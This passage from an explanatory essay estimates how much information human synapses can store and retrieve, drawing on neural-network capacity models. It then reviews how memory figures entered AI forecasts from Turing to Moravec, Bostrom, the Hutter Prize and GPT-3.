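The tenfold increase is also hard to reproduce. Wickman's 100 terabytes already assumed 8 bits per synapse, so replacing that with 4.7 bits would lower the estimate to 59 terabytes. Even an estimate that assumed one bit per synapse would rise only by a factor of 4.7. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from a higher synapse count, which Bartol and colleagues didn't measure.

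Scaling up the block of rat tissue would give a still larger number, but it would be too high. The block came from a layer packed with fine branches and spines, whereas much of a human brain consists of cell bodies, blood vessels and long-distance fibres, where there are few synapses or none. The block had about 2.5 synapses per cubic micrometre. At that density, a 1.4-litre human brain would have 3.5 × 10¹⁵ synapses, which could hold about two petabytes at 4.7 bits each.

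Applying the 4.7 bits to a human brain is doubtful too. It assumes that synapses throughout the brain are as precise as those in CA1, but the estimate for synapses in the nearby dentate gyrus is about two bits lower. Bartol and colleagues say that other regions would need to be measured. It also assumes that human synapses resemble those of young laboratory rats, which may be true but can't be established from rat data alone.

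The multiplication also assumes that every synapse stores something different, but the matched pairs are an exception. If two spine heads are almost the same size, the second adds very little information. Only about 20 of the 287 spines in the block belonged to such pairs, so this alone would lower the total by a few percent. But many axons carry related signals, and synapses with similar histories would partly duplicate each other even on different axons.

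If the brain has 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each holds 2 to 4.7 bits, together they would hold between 25 and 180 terabytes, before any losses when the brain reads the information back. AI Impacts' range of 10 to 100 terabytes is fairly sensible, although the reasoning behind it was weak.

### Storage for emulating a brain

Some larger figures come from people who want to know how much computer storage it would take to emulate a brain, that is, to run a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a table of such requirements in 2008. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation needs, and they didn't claim to know that. Some of their rows are:

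| What the simulation keeps track of | Items stored | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections, 5 bytes each | 50 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10¹⁶ variables, 1 byte each | 10,000 |
| Amounts of small chemicals in each part | 10¹⁸ variables, 1 byte each | 1,000,000 |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ molecules, 31 bytes each | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

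Every row describes the same brain with the same memories. The numbers grow because the simulation records more about the tissue. Similarly, a high-resolution scan of a printed page can take up several megabytes, most of which describes the paper and the edges of the ink, while the text itself compresses to a few hundred bytes.

Gwern Branwen's essay uses 8,000 terabytes as the size of an average brain, a figure that comes from the row for spiking neurons. This figure is 68 times the 120 terabytes calculated above. A factor of five comes from assuming 10¹⁵ connections instead of 2 × 10¹⁴, and the rest comes from storing 64 bits per connection instead of 4.7. Half of the 64 bits identify the neurons that the connection joins. The other half record its state from moment to moment, much of which the brain wouldn't keep.

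Nowinski's estimate is even more clearly about description. The aim was to find out how much storage a complete map of the human brain's synapses would need. The most detailed version uses 46 bytes per synapse:

- 14 bytes to identify the two neurons and the exact points where they meet
- 24 bytes for the positions of the two sides of the synapse
- 8 bytes for their radii.

A simpler version uses 9 bytes and leaves out position and size. The map would take between 0.14 and 95 petabytes, depending on the version and the number of synapses. Only the radii have much to do with a synapse's strength, and Nowinski allows 64 bits for them. By Bartol and colleagues' figures, about 5 bits would cover all the meaningful differences in size.

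Compression would make these files much smaller, but their size would still measure how much it takes to describe a brain, including what all brains share and what has no effect on memory. If an emulation worked, its compressed size would be an upper limit on the person's memory, though the true amount could be far lower.

Sandberg and Bostrom also list other people's estimates of the brain's memory. The list includes Landauer's billion bits and figures for complete wiring diagrams, which go as high as 10¹⁶ bits. By far the largest is a 2003 estimate of 10⁸⁴³² bits, based on the idea that the brain stores memories as relations between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this much information in a brain would exceed a limit that physicists derive from black holes.

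The figure of 10⁸⁴³² bits looks like a count of possibilities mistaken for a count of bits. There are about 10⁸⁴³² ways to choose one neuron's 1,000 partners from 10¹¹ neurons. The number of bits needed to specify one choice is the base-2 logarithm of that, about 28,000 per neuron or 28 per connection.

Some of those 28 bits could store memory, if experience affects which neurons connect. But a neuron can form a synapse only where its axon passes close to a dendrite, which rules out nearly all of the 10¹¹ candidates. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of 3 to 5 bits per synapse, based on the geometry of neurons. If the choice of partners added that much to the 4.7 bits for strength, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses could hold roughly 190 to 240 terabytes.

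## How much of that could a neural network get back out?

The synapses of a human brain could hold perhaps 25 to 180 terabytes, but nobody has measured how much of that the brain can retrieve. Theorists have calculated this for simplified model networks, most of which can retrieve less than one bit per synapse.

### Filling in a pattern

An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole pattern from part of it, as when a person hears four notes and remembers the rest of the tune. John Hopfield described the best-known version in 1982. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every neuron connects to every other. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the connection between two neurons if their states match and subtracts 1 if they differ.

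Suppose six neurons store the pattern + + + − − −, and the network then starts from + + − − − −, with the third neuron wrong. Each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the connection between them and adds up the results. For the third neuron, the first two contribute +1 each. The last three also contribute +1 each, because they are off and their connections to it are negative. The total is +5, so the neuron switches on. The same calculation leaves the other five unchanged, so the network has recovered the stored pattern.

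The same connections can store many patterns, because storing a new one adds to their existing strengths. But the patterns interfere with each other. In a network of 10,000 neurons with 1,400 random patterns, the pattern the network is retrieving pushes each neuron the right way with a strength of about 10,000. The other patterns add a random push, typically of about √(10,000 × 1,400), or 3,700. This is enough to flip about 4 neurons in 1,000, which does little harm. With 3,000 patterns, the random push would flip about 34 in 1,000, and each wrong neuron makes further mistakes more likely.

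A Hopfield network can recall at most about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Lepre (2026) explains in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* that beyond this limit, the network loses all its memories at once. At the limit, 10,000 neurons hold about 1,400 patterns of 10,000 bits each, or 14 million bits. That is 0.14 bits for each of the 10⁸ connections. The connections between two neurons have the same strength in both directions, so it is also fair to count each pair as one connection, which doubles the figure to 0.28 bits.

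More precise synapses wouldn't raise the limit, according to *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020). The paper describes other networks that store far more patterns, for example by letting neurons interact in threes. But 10,000 neurons form about 3,300 times as many trios as pairs. If each trio has its own adjustable strength, a network can store many more patterns without storing more bits in each strength.

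A network can also store many more patterns if it only has to recognize them. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of about one bit per synapse. A network with N² synapses can recall roughly N items of N bits each, or recognize roughly N² items, because recording that an item has been seen before takes only about one bit. By that rule, a network with 10⁸ synapses could recall about 10,000 patterns or recognize about 100 million. This fits Standing's finding that people recognize far more pictures than they can recall.

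### On-off synapses

In 1969, David Willshaw and two colleagues described a network with even simpler synapses, each of which is either on or off. The network learns to produce one pattern when it receives another. A synapse switches on the first time the neurons on both sides of it are active together, and then stays on.

This works best when few neurons are active at a time. Suppose 10,000 input neurons connect to 10,000 output neurons, and every pattern has 13 active neurons. After the network stores about 410,000 pairs of patterns, half of the 10⁸ synapses are on. To recall a pattern, the network activates the 13 input neurons paired with it, and every output neuron that receives all 13 signals responds. The right output neurons always respond, but a wrong one responds only if its synapses from all 13 inputs happen to be on, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. With 10,000 output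 neurons, about one wrong neuron responds each time.

Specifying which 13 of 10,000 neurons are chosen takes about 140 bits, so the network holds about 57 million bits, minus a few bits per pattern to account for errors. That is somewhat under 0.57 bits per synapse. Larger networks slowly approach a limit of ln 2, or 0.69 bits per synapse. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, point out that this limit depends on the task and on how errors are counted. When they measured how well a single neuron with such synapses could tell learned patterns from new ones, the best result was 0.11 bits per synapse.

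It is "widely believed, though not proved" that networks which complete patterns can't store more than a fraction of a bit per synapse, according to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*.

Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, argue that real networks are too small to reach the limit. They simulated networks of a realistic size, with tens of thousands of neurons, showing them each pattern once. These networks stored only 20% to 40% of what the theory predicts for infinitely large ones. That figure counts only patterns kept without a single error, but tolerating small errors raised the number of stored patterns by only about 30%.

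They also note that in a Willshaw network filled to its limit, a pattern stays stable only if the network starts from almost exactly that pattern. Such a network can confirm that it has stored a complete pattern, but it can't recall the rest of a memory from part of it, which is what people mostly use memory for.

### When new memories overwrite old ones

Unlike real synapses, the connections in Hopfield's network can grow without limit. In 1986, the physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed giving each connection a maximum strength. If a new pattern would push a connection past its maximum, the connection keeps its current strength. With this limit, the network never collapses, because new patterns gradually erase old ones.

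Lepre calculates that with the best choice of maximum, a network retains its most recent patterns, about 0.04 per neuron. A network of 10,000 neurons would therefore retain about the last 400 patterns, or 0.04 bits per connection. If the maximum is lower, new patterns erase old ones sooner, and if it is higher, too many old traces interfere. A moderate amount of random misfiring cuts the number of retained patterns to a tenth.

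In that network, each connection has 71 possible strengths, all equally likely. Counting strengths, as anatomists do, would give a capacity of log₂ 71, or 6.1 bits, per connection. That is about 150 times what the network can retrieve per connection, or 75 times if the two directions between a pair of neurons count as one connection.

Synapses with only two states have a harder time. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, describes synapses that each have a probability q of changing whenever the network stores something. After t further memories, the share of synapses that still carry a particular one is

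q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If q is 0.5, half the synapses record a new memory, but only 0.05% still carry it after ten more memories. If q is 0.01, only 1% record it, but 0.9% still carry it after ten more. A high q therefore leaves a strong trace that is soon overwritten, while a low q leaves a longer-lasting trace that may be too faint for a network to read.

Fusi's solution is to give synapses hidden states that make their strength easier or harder to change without affecting its current value. In the latest version, memories start strong, and the number a network can retain grows in proportion to the number of synapses. Barrett and van Rossum tested an earlier version with six states and found that it held less information than a plain six-state synapse with the best possible learning rule. Counting memories and measuring information can lead to different conclusions because a network may hold more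 bits in many faint memories than in a few clear ones.

Barrett and van Rossum also found that each extra synapse on a neuron adds the same amount of information up to a critical number. Past that, the total grows with the square root of the number of synapses, so four times as many synapses store only twice as much. For two-state synapses with 0.5% of inputs active at a time, the critical number was close to 10,000, which is about how many synapses a neuron in the hippocampus has.

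Giving each synapse more possible strengths made little difference below the critical number, and helped only up to a point above it. So even if Bartol and colleagues are right that a synapse has 26 distinguishable strengths, a network might retrieve little more from it than from a simple switch.

### Growing new connections

The models described so far have fixed wiring, but the adult brain keeps forming and removing synapses. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the brain could store much more by changing where its synapses are than by adjusting their strengths. If a new synapse could link a neuron to any of 10,000 neighbours, its location alone could store log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits.

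One of their examples is a small Willshaw network with 49 synapses, of which 21 are still off after learning. Removing those 21 doesn't change what the network does. The remaining 28 store the same total information, so the information per synapse is 1.75 times as high, and the network can use the 21 spare synapses elsewhere.

In their model of the adult brain, unused synapses keep disappearing and new ones appear at random. Those that form where they are needed to store a memory become permanent. Over time, this shifts a fixed number of synapses to where they are most useful. For very sparse patterns, the retrievable information per synapse can come close to the theoretical maximum that a synapse's location can carry. A network with connections as sparse as those in real cortex stored very little when its wiring was fixed.

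This is a convincing argument that counting only synaptic strengths can underestimate what a network can retrieve. But the largest gains require the brain to replay the same memories many times while the synapses move, and to place nearly every synapse to store a memory. If synapses averaged five retrievable bits each, the brain's total would be about 10¹⁵ bits.

### Measuring the connections themselves

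All these figures depend on what a network can retrieve. In *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, Xinhao Fan and Shreesh Mysore instead calculate how much information the connections contain. Their network stores patterns much as Hopfield's does, but its neurons can be active to any degree. They derive a formula for how much someone would learn about one stored pattern by looking at a group of connections.

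Each connection held a little information about every pattern, and less about each one as the number of patterns grew. A group of connections held more information than the sum of what each held alone, and the total grew with roughly the 1.1 power of the number of connections. If this were true of a whole network, the number of patterns it could hold would grow slightly faster than the number of neurons, whereas in Hopfield's network it grows in proportion. Fan and Mysore treat their result as an upper limit on what a network can retrieve.

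The power of 1.1 is uncertain, because the confidence intervals from two sets of simulations, 0.99 to 1.16 and 0.97 to 1.14, both include 1. A separate test did find that information per connection rose with group size. Extending the trend to 10⁸ connections would make the total about six times as large as simple proportion would, but the groups had at most 20 connections, which is a small base for that extrapolation. The method doesn't yet provide an estimate for a brain.

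### Why do people seem to remember so little?

The table applies the models' results to 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

| Model | Bits per synapse | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network with limited strengths | 0.04 | 8 × 10¹² |
| One neuron recognizing patterns, at best | 0.11 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Willshaw network, theoretical limit | 0.69 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses a simpler method to reach about one bit per synapse. It starts with 5 to 10 bits for a synapse's strength and location, then divides by 10 as a "plausible allowance for redundancy". It assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, so its total is 10¹⁵ bits. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the total would be 1 to 2 × 10¹⁴ bits.

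A retrievable capacity of 10¹⁴ bits is therefore a reasonable, if generous, round figure. It is 100,000 times Landauer's estimate of functional content.

The simplest explanation is that people never take in enough to fill the space. At 2 bits per waking second, storing 10¹⁴ bits would take about 2.4 million years, and even at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, it would take nearly half a million. A lifetime of facts and events would leave such a store almost empty. This doesn't explain why the brain has so many synapses, though. Barrett and van Rossum point out that synapses use a lot of energy, so it would be strange if the brain had evolved to maintain 99.999% of them unused.

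Skills and perceptual learning, which memory tests don't measure, must take up some of the space. Paul Reber, a psychologist, told Scientific American that people take in much more than they can report remembering. To fill 10¹⁴ bits in 70 years, a person would have to store about 68,000 bits every waking second. The senses deliver far more than that, but nobody has shown that skills and perception require storage on this scale. If skills and perceptual learning took up 100 times as much space as facts and events, the gap would still be a factor of 1,000.

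Redundancy, which Merkle emphasizes, is the usual explanation, but protection against noise can't easily account for the whole gap. If the brain stored each bit in many places and went with the majority, 100 copies would almost always be enough to get the bit right, even if each copy were wrong 30% of the time. It would need 100,000 copies only if each were right about 51% of the time. Protection against damage doesn't seem to need that many either. When Knoblauch and colleagues switched off half the neurons in one part of their simulated network, older memories survived better than recent ones because more of the synapses they needed were already in place.

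A different kind of redundancy could account for more. A computer program that detects edges in a photograph can apply the same few numbers to every part of the image in turn. The brain processes the whole scene at once, so it needs a separate set of synapses for each part of the visual field. If detecting an edge takes 1,000 synapses and the brain repeats them in 100,000 places, it uses 10⁸ synapses to store only 1,000 different strengths. If most of the brain's synapses are copies that let it process everything at once, multiplying the number of synapses by any number of bits per synapse overstates what the brain has learned.

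Landauer suspected that spare hardware makes memory flexible. *Memory Without Organization* (Landauer, 1975) describes an earlier model in which items are stored in no meaningful order, so a search has to spread outwards in all directions until it finds the right one. Extra copies of a fact would shorten the search. With one copy, a search would cover half the store on average, but with 1,000 copies scattered at random, it would cover about a thousandth.

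Spare capacity also lets a network recall memories from weaker cues. In the simple networks that Fusi reviews, interference grows with the square root of the number of memories, and how weak a cue can be depends directly on how far a memory stands out from that interference. A network that stores a hundredth as many memories can therefore work with cues a tenth as strong. This seems to be the best support for Landauer's suggestion, since people often remember a great deal from a slight hint. But to explain the whole factor of 100,000, the cues would have to be about 300 times weaker, and people aren't obviously that good at recall. Without any cues, Standing's volunteers recalled only about a quarter of the 200 pictures they had just seen.

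Several moderate causes could together reduce 10¹⁴ bits to the plausible range for functional content. If a tenth of synapses store lasting memories, reliability requires ten copies of each memory, and recall from poor cues reduces capacity by another factor of 100, then 10¹⁰ bits remain, which is at the top of that range. These factors are guesses, and they partly overlap because a memory that stands out more clearly also withstands noise better.

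### Memory outside the synapses

The brain might also store memories outside its synapses, perhaps even in DNA. If each of its 86 billion neurons could freely rewrite its own 6-billion-bit copy of the genome, together they could hold about 5 × 10²⁰ bits. But no one has found a mechanism that would let a neuron record an experience in its DNA sequence and later turn it back into spikes.

Fusi notes that the other molecules known to be involved in changing synapses last from a few hours to a few months, so a memory can outlast them only if new molecules copy the state of the old ones. A protein called CaMKII might do this, because new CaMKII molecules at a synapse take on whichever state, active or inactive, most of the existing ones are in. But a group of molecules that settles into one of two states stores only one bit, however many molecules it contains, so much of the raw capacity would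 go into keeping the memory stable.

A more modest version of the idea seems likely to be right. Synapses contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and fewer than a tenth of them are receptors for the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. The rest could provide hidden states like those in Fusi's models, and measurements of synapse size might not detect them. The brain could then hold more than the anatomical estimates suggest. Landauer's estimate would stay the same, so the gap between it and the brain's capacity would be wider.

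## Have memory estimates helped to predict when machines match people?

Anyone predicting when a machine could match a person has to decide how much memory the machine needs. If it only needs to hold what people remember, Landauer's figure of a billion bits applies, and computers passed that long ago. If it needs as much storage as all of a brain's synapses could hold, the target is hundreds of thousands of times larger. Forecasters have used figures of both sizes.

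### Turing's billion digits

Alan Turing introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

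Mahoney writes that Turing didn't explain where his figure of a billion bits came from, but Turing did give some reasons later in the paper. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he preferred the lower ones. He thought most of the brain's storage probably held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore be surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least when the human player was blind. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

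This was a guess about what share of an uncertain total the game would need. Turing also used the figure to work out how long it would take to write the program. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would write

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

as long as they never had to throw anything away. He called the problem "mainly one of programming" and thought that faster machines were probably unnecessary, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. But that compares one part with one cell. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, while a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions one after another.

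Turing wanted a quicker method than sixty people typing for fifty years. He suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". Most of the billion bits would then come from education. This is much closer to how people eventually built such machines. But it undermines his remark about speed, because a machine that has to learn a billion bits needs far more computation than one that has them programmed in.

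A typical home computer in 2000 had about a billion bits of working memory, as Turing had predicted. Mahoney calls the prediction remarkably accurate, since Turing made it before anyone had described the steady growth of computer hardware. But no machine in 2000 could play the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted, and Mahoney wrote in 2009 that none had yet passed. A machine did that well roughly 25 years later than Turing predicted, in an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, and took the model for the person 73% of the time.

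### Merkle and the hardware of 1988

Drawing on Landauer's estimate, Merkle wrote that if human memory held only a few hundred megabytes, people could build a device with human skills and abilities using "little more hardware than we now have", provided they knew how to organize the hardware.

As the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) notes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supercomputers in 1990 had about a billion bytes of memory, or eight times Landauer's figure. But they did only about a billion calculations a second, and Moravec estimates that matching a brain takes 100,000 times that speed.

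Merkle's argument depends on an estimate of all the hardware behind human abilities, but Landauer estimated only how much people know. A chess master might be able to write down everything she knows about chess in a few books. To play, she also has to search that knowledge and apply it to a new position before her time runs out, and we can't tell from the length of the books how much computation that takes.

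The condition about organization also makes the claim hard to test, because the claim's defenders can blame any failure on bad organization. A much better method might still give a machine like those of 1988 impressive abilities, but Landauer's figure can't establish that such a method exists.

### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) gave separate dates for when computers would match the brain's speed and its memory. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. At 200 calculations a second for each connection, the brain would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil expected a personal computer specialized for neural networks to reach that speed in 2012 and to match the brain's memory, with one value for each connection, in 2019.

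Memory came later because he assumed it would only double every 18 months, while total speed would quadruple, since the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double. His starting machine was about 150 million times slower than his figure for the brain. Quadrupling its speed every 18 months would close that gap in about 20 years, while doubling it would take about 41 years, until 2033.

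The slower schedule looks more realistic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, does about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. That was less than a two-hundredth of the speed Kurzweil wanted, ten years after his date.

Kurzweil wrote that the hardware's architecture and organization mattered at least as much as its capacity, and that the machine would then have to learn, as people do for a couple of decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a machine would need 10¹³ bits of memory to work like a brain in general and 10¹⁸ bits to copy one particular brain.

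### Why Moravec and Bostrom concentrated on speed

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so if the computing needed grows in proportion to size, matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

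Moravec used memory only as a check. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds a byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's computing power, about the same ratio as in computers throughout their history.

The match is weak support for the forecast. The byte was an assumption, and a brain need not have the same ratio of memory to speed as a computer. Moravec explained the ratio by what suits computer users. A machine with a megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its whole memory, and customers find machines with much more memory relative to their speed unpleasantly slow.

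In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls first estimating the brain's computing power at about 10¹² operations a second and writing this up in 1974, when the computers available to AI researchers did about a million. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 he had postponed his forecast and expected the gap to close in another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought progress in hardware costs had slowed. Grace knew of no evidence of such a slowdown.

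The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that forecasters could ignore memory. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate. Extrapolating from the fastest supercomputer of 1997, he expected hardware to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

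Bostrom ignored memory because he reasoned that any computer fast enough to imitate a brain would have more than enough of it. Computers had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse passes on about 100 signals a second, so a computer fast enough to imitate it would have at least 100 bytes for it. A synapse probably stores less than that, and Bostrom thought one byte more likely. If clever programming cut the computation needed a thousandfold, as in Moravec's estimate, memory could become the tighter limit, but Bostrom expected the same programming to reduce the memory needed too.

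Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were about right. The fastest passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ by 2018. But the rule about memory did not hold for cheap machines. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every 3,500 operations per second. It reached Moravec's speed in the decade he predicted, at a launch price of about $1,600, but with less than a four-thousandth of the memory he expected. Disks are much cheaper than memory, but they are too slow for a program that uses all of its stored values many times a second.

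### A gigabyte of Wikipedia

Memory estimates also helped Mahoney decide how much text a program should have to learn from in his benchmark, in which programmers compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. At one bit per character, a gigabyte of English compresses to 10⁹ bits, which matches both Turing's figure for storage capacity and Landauer's estimate of long-term memory, which Mahoney cited.

He also had an argument that compressing text well enough would amount to passing the Turing test. A good compressor has to assign a probability to every possible text. Suppose a program's probabilities were the same as a person's, including for whole conversations. Given a question q, it could work out the probability of each answer a from

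P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If it then picked answers with those probabilities, it would reply just as the person would, and no interrogator could tell them apart.

That argument is convincing for perfect probabilities, but a benchmark score is an average over a billion characters, most of which test very little. In an encyclopedia article that takes 9,000 bits to compress, a program that doesn't know Canberra is the capital of Australia might lose 10 bits where the name first appears, or about 0.1% of the total. It could make up the loss by learning how Wikipedia formats dates. Two programs with nearly the same score could therefore give very different answers in a conversation.

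The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds a prize for the same task. According to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* page, the nominal fund is €500,000, and an entrant who beats the record by 1% receives 1% of it. The page claims that the file to be compressed contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has, so a program that compressed it better than a human could should be smarter than a human.

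Even if the amounts are similar, a person's knowledge differs from an encyclopedia's. An average adult knows very little of what is in a gigabyte of encyclopedia articles, but a great deal about her own street, job and relatives that no encyclopedia mentions. Turing's figure was for a machine's storage, Landauer's was for what a person retains, and the third is the size of a compressed file of what other people wrote. Their agreement at 10⁹ bits is no reason to think that a gigabyte of text is enough to learn from.

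The record given on the prize's page is about 116 megabytes, or 0.93 bits per character. That is slightly better than Mahoney's estimate of how well people predict ordinary English. Nobody has measured how well people would predict this file, which contains a lot of easily compressed formatting. Still, if a score near the human level were enough for human-level intelligence, the winning programs should show some sign of it, but these compressors can't hold a conversation. Mahoney's claims were more cautious than those on the prize's page. He wrote that nobody knew whether the benchmark would lead to AI, and that a good language model would still be different from a useful system.

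The idea behind the contest has been much more successful than the contest. Companies train large language models to predict the next token of a text, and this training reduces the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn language from unlabelled text alone, and these models have largely shown that one can. But according to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

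The essay attributes this to the rules. Entrants get roughly one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of working memory, and the size of the program counts towards the score. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress about 800 terabytes to offset its extra size. The essay therefore describes a model like GPT-5 as "stupider than a cat" when scored on a single gigabyte.

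An entrant can get around the size rule by submitting a small, untrained program that learns from the text as it runs, so the file never has to include the learned values. The Hutter Prize accepts this approach, but according to its page, the large neural networks that have achieved record compression this way are too slow for the contest. Computation therefore limited such networks more than storage did. On Mahoney's benchmark, which is less strict about computing time, the programmer Fabrice Bellard beat a leading conventional compressor with a network of 56 million parameters running on one graphics card.

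Mahoney's gigabyte, based on an estimate of what one person remembers, also turned out to be a bad guide to how much text language models should be trained on. The models later improved greatly when researchers trained them on far more. Mahoney had thought that a larger file would produce worse models, because a program could evaluate a sentence by counting similar ones instead of learning grammar and meaning. His worry was reasonable in 2006, when programs that counted phrases were common.

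### The price of everyone's knowledge

Mahoney later estimated that automating all human labour would cost about $1 quadrillion. This would pay for billions of machines to replace everybody, so it doesn't conflict with the idea that a single human-level program might be cheap. One step in the estimate is to multiply the bits in one person's memory by the number of people, which gives 8 × 10¹⁸ bits with Landauer's figure and a population of 8 billion.

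The product is an upper limit because people share most of what they know. Two accountants in the same town know the same language, tax rules and streets, and a machine has to learn these only once. If 99% of each person's knowledge is also available from someone else or from a book, 8 × 10¹⁶ bits remain.

If people can pass on what they know at 10 bits a second, a billion bits takes about 28,000 hours. At a hypothetical $5 an hour, collecting that much from each of 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 quadrillion. If only 1% of it is unshared, collecting just that part would cost about $11 trillion. The cost is proportional to the unshared fraction, which no one has measured.

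Landauer's figure also includes a lot of knowledge that no employer needs. To replace a dental receptionist, a machine might have to know which patients are always late, but it wouldn't have to recognize the receptionist's holiday photographs. It could also learn about the patients on the job, as a new receptionist would. The calculation requires an estimate of how much unwritten knowledge work depends on, which memory experiments don't measure.

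For the hardware, Mahoney assumed that a tenth of the brain handles language and set the goal at 10¹³ bits of memory and 10¹⁴ operations per character. That is 10,000 times as much memory as the figure behind his benchmark, so although he relied on Landauer's estimate, he didn't treat it as the amount of memory a machine would need.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Memory figure (bits) | Date given | What happened |
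|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ | about 2000 | Home computers had the memory; the game took until about 2025 |
| Merkle, 1988 | slightly over 10⁹ | none | Supercomputers already had the memory |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 10¹⁴ values | 2019 | A few thousand dollars' worth of disks could hold them; a personal computer's working memory could not |
| Moravec, 1998 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 2020s | The speed arrived on time, with far less working memory |
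| Bostrom, 1998 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2004 to 2024, from speed alone | Supercomputers reached the speeds on time |

The largest memory figure in the table is about 4 million times the smallest. If memory doubles every 18 months, that difference moves the predicted date by 33 years. A forecaster could therefore get almost any date between the 1980s and the 2020s by choosing which kind of memory to count. Steady doubling also makes a poor estimate look better than it is, because an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by only five years.

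Computers matched estimates of human memory capacity well before AI models could do skilled human work. As of December 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, helps to explain the delay. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. By Moravec's account, the best supercomputers of 1998 could have a trillion bytes of memory, easily enough to hold GPT-3, and do a trillion calculations a second. Producing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, so such a machine could have run GPT-3 at about two words a second.

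But OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which would have taken the supercomputer of 1998 about 9,500 years. The training text, about 300 billion tokens, was also roughly a thousand times the size of Mahoney's benchmark. A machine could have held GPT-3 more than twenty years before it was built, but nobody could have trained it then. GPT-3 was also far less capable than the models of 2026, which took much more computation to train.

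A memory estimate can support a more modest conclusion about the earliest date a machine could match a person. If a machine has to know everything a person knows, it needs at least enough storage to hold the person's functional content. By Landauer's figure, supercomputers had that much storage before he published. The figure can't give a latest date, because a machine can have enough storage without holding any useful knowledge.

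### Do any current forecasts use memory?

By the 2010s, storage was too cheap to be the obstacle. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) priced disks at $30 a terabyte, so the 10 to 100 terabytes it attributes to the brain would cost $300 to $3,000. Spread over five years, that is at most 7 cents an hour. AI Impacts put the cost of matching the brain's computation at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It calculated from these figures that storage cost between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth as much as computation. The comparison understates the cost of storage, because disks are much slower than the memory a working model needs, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

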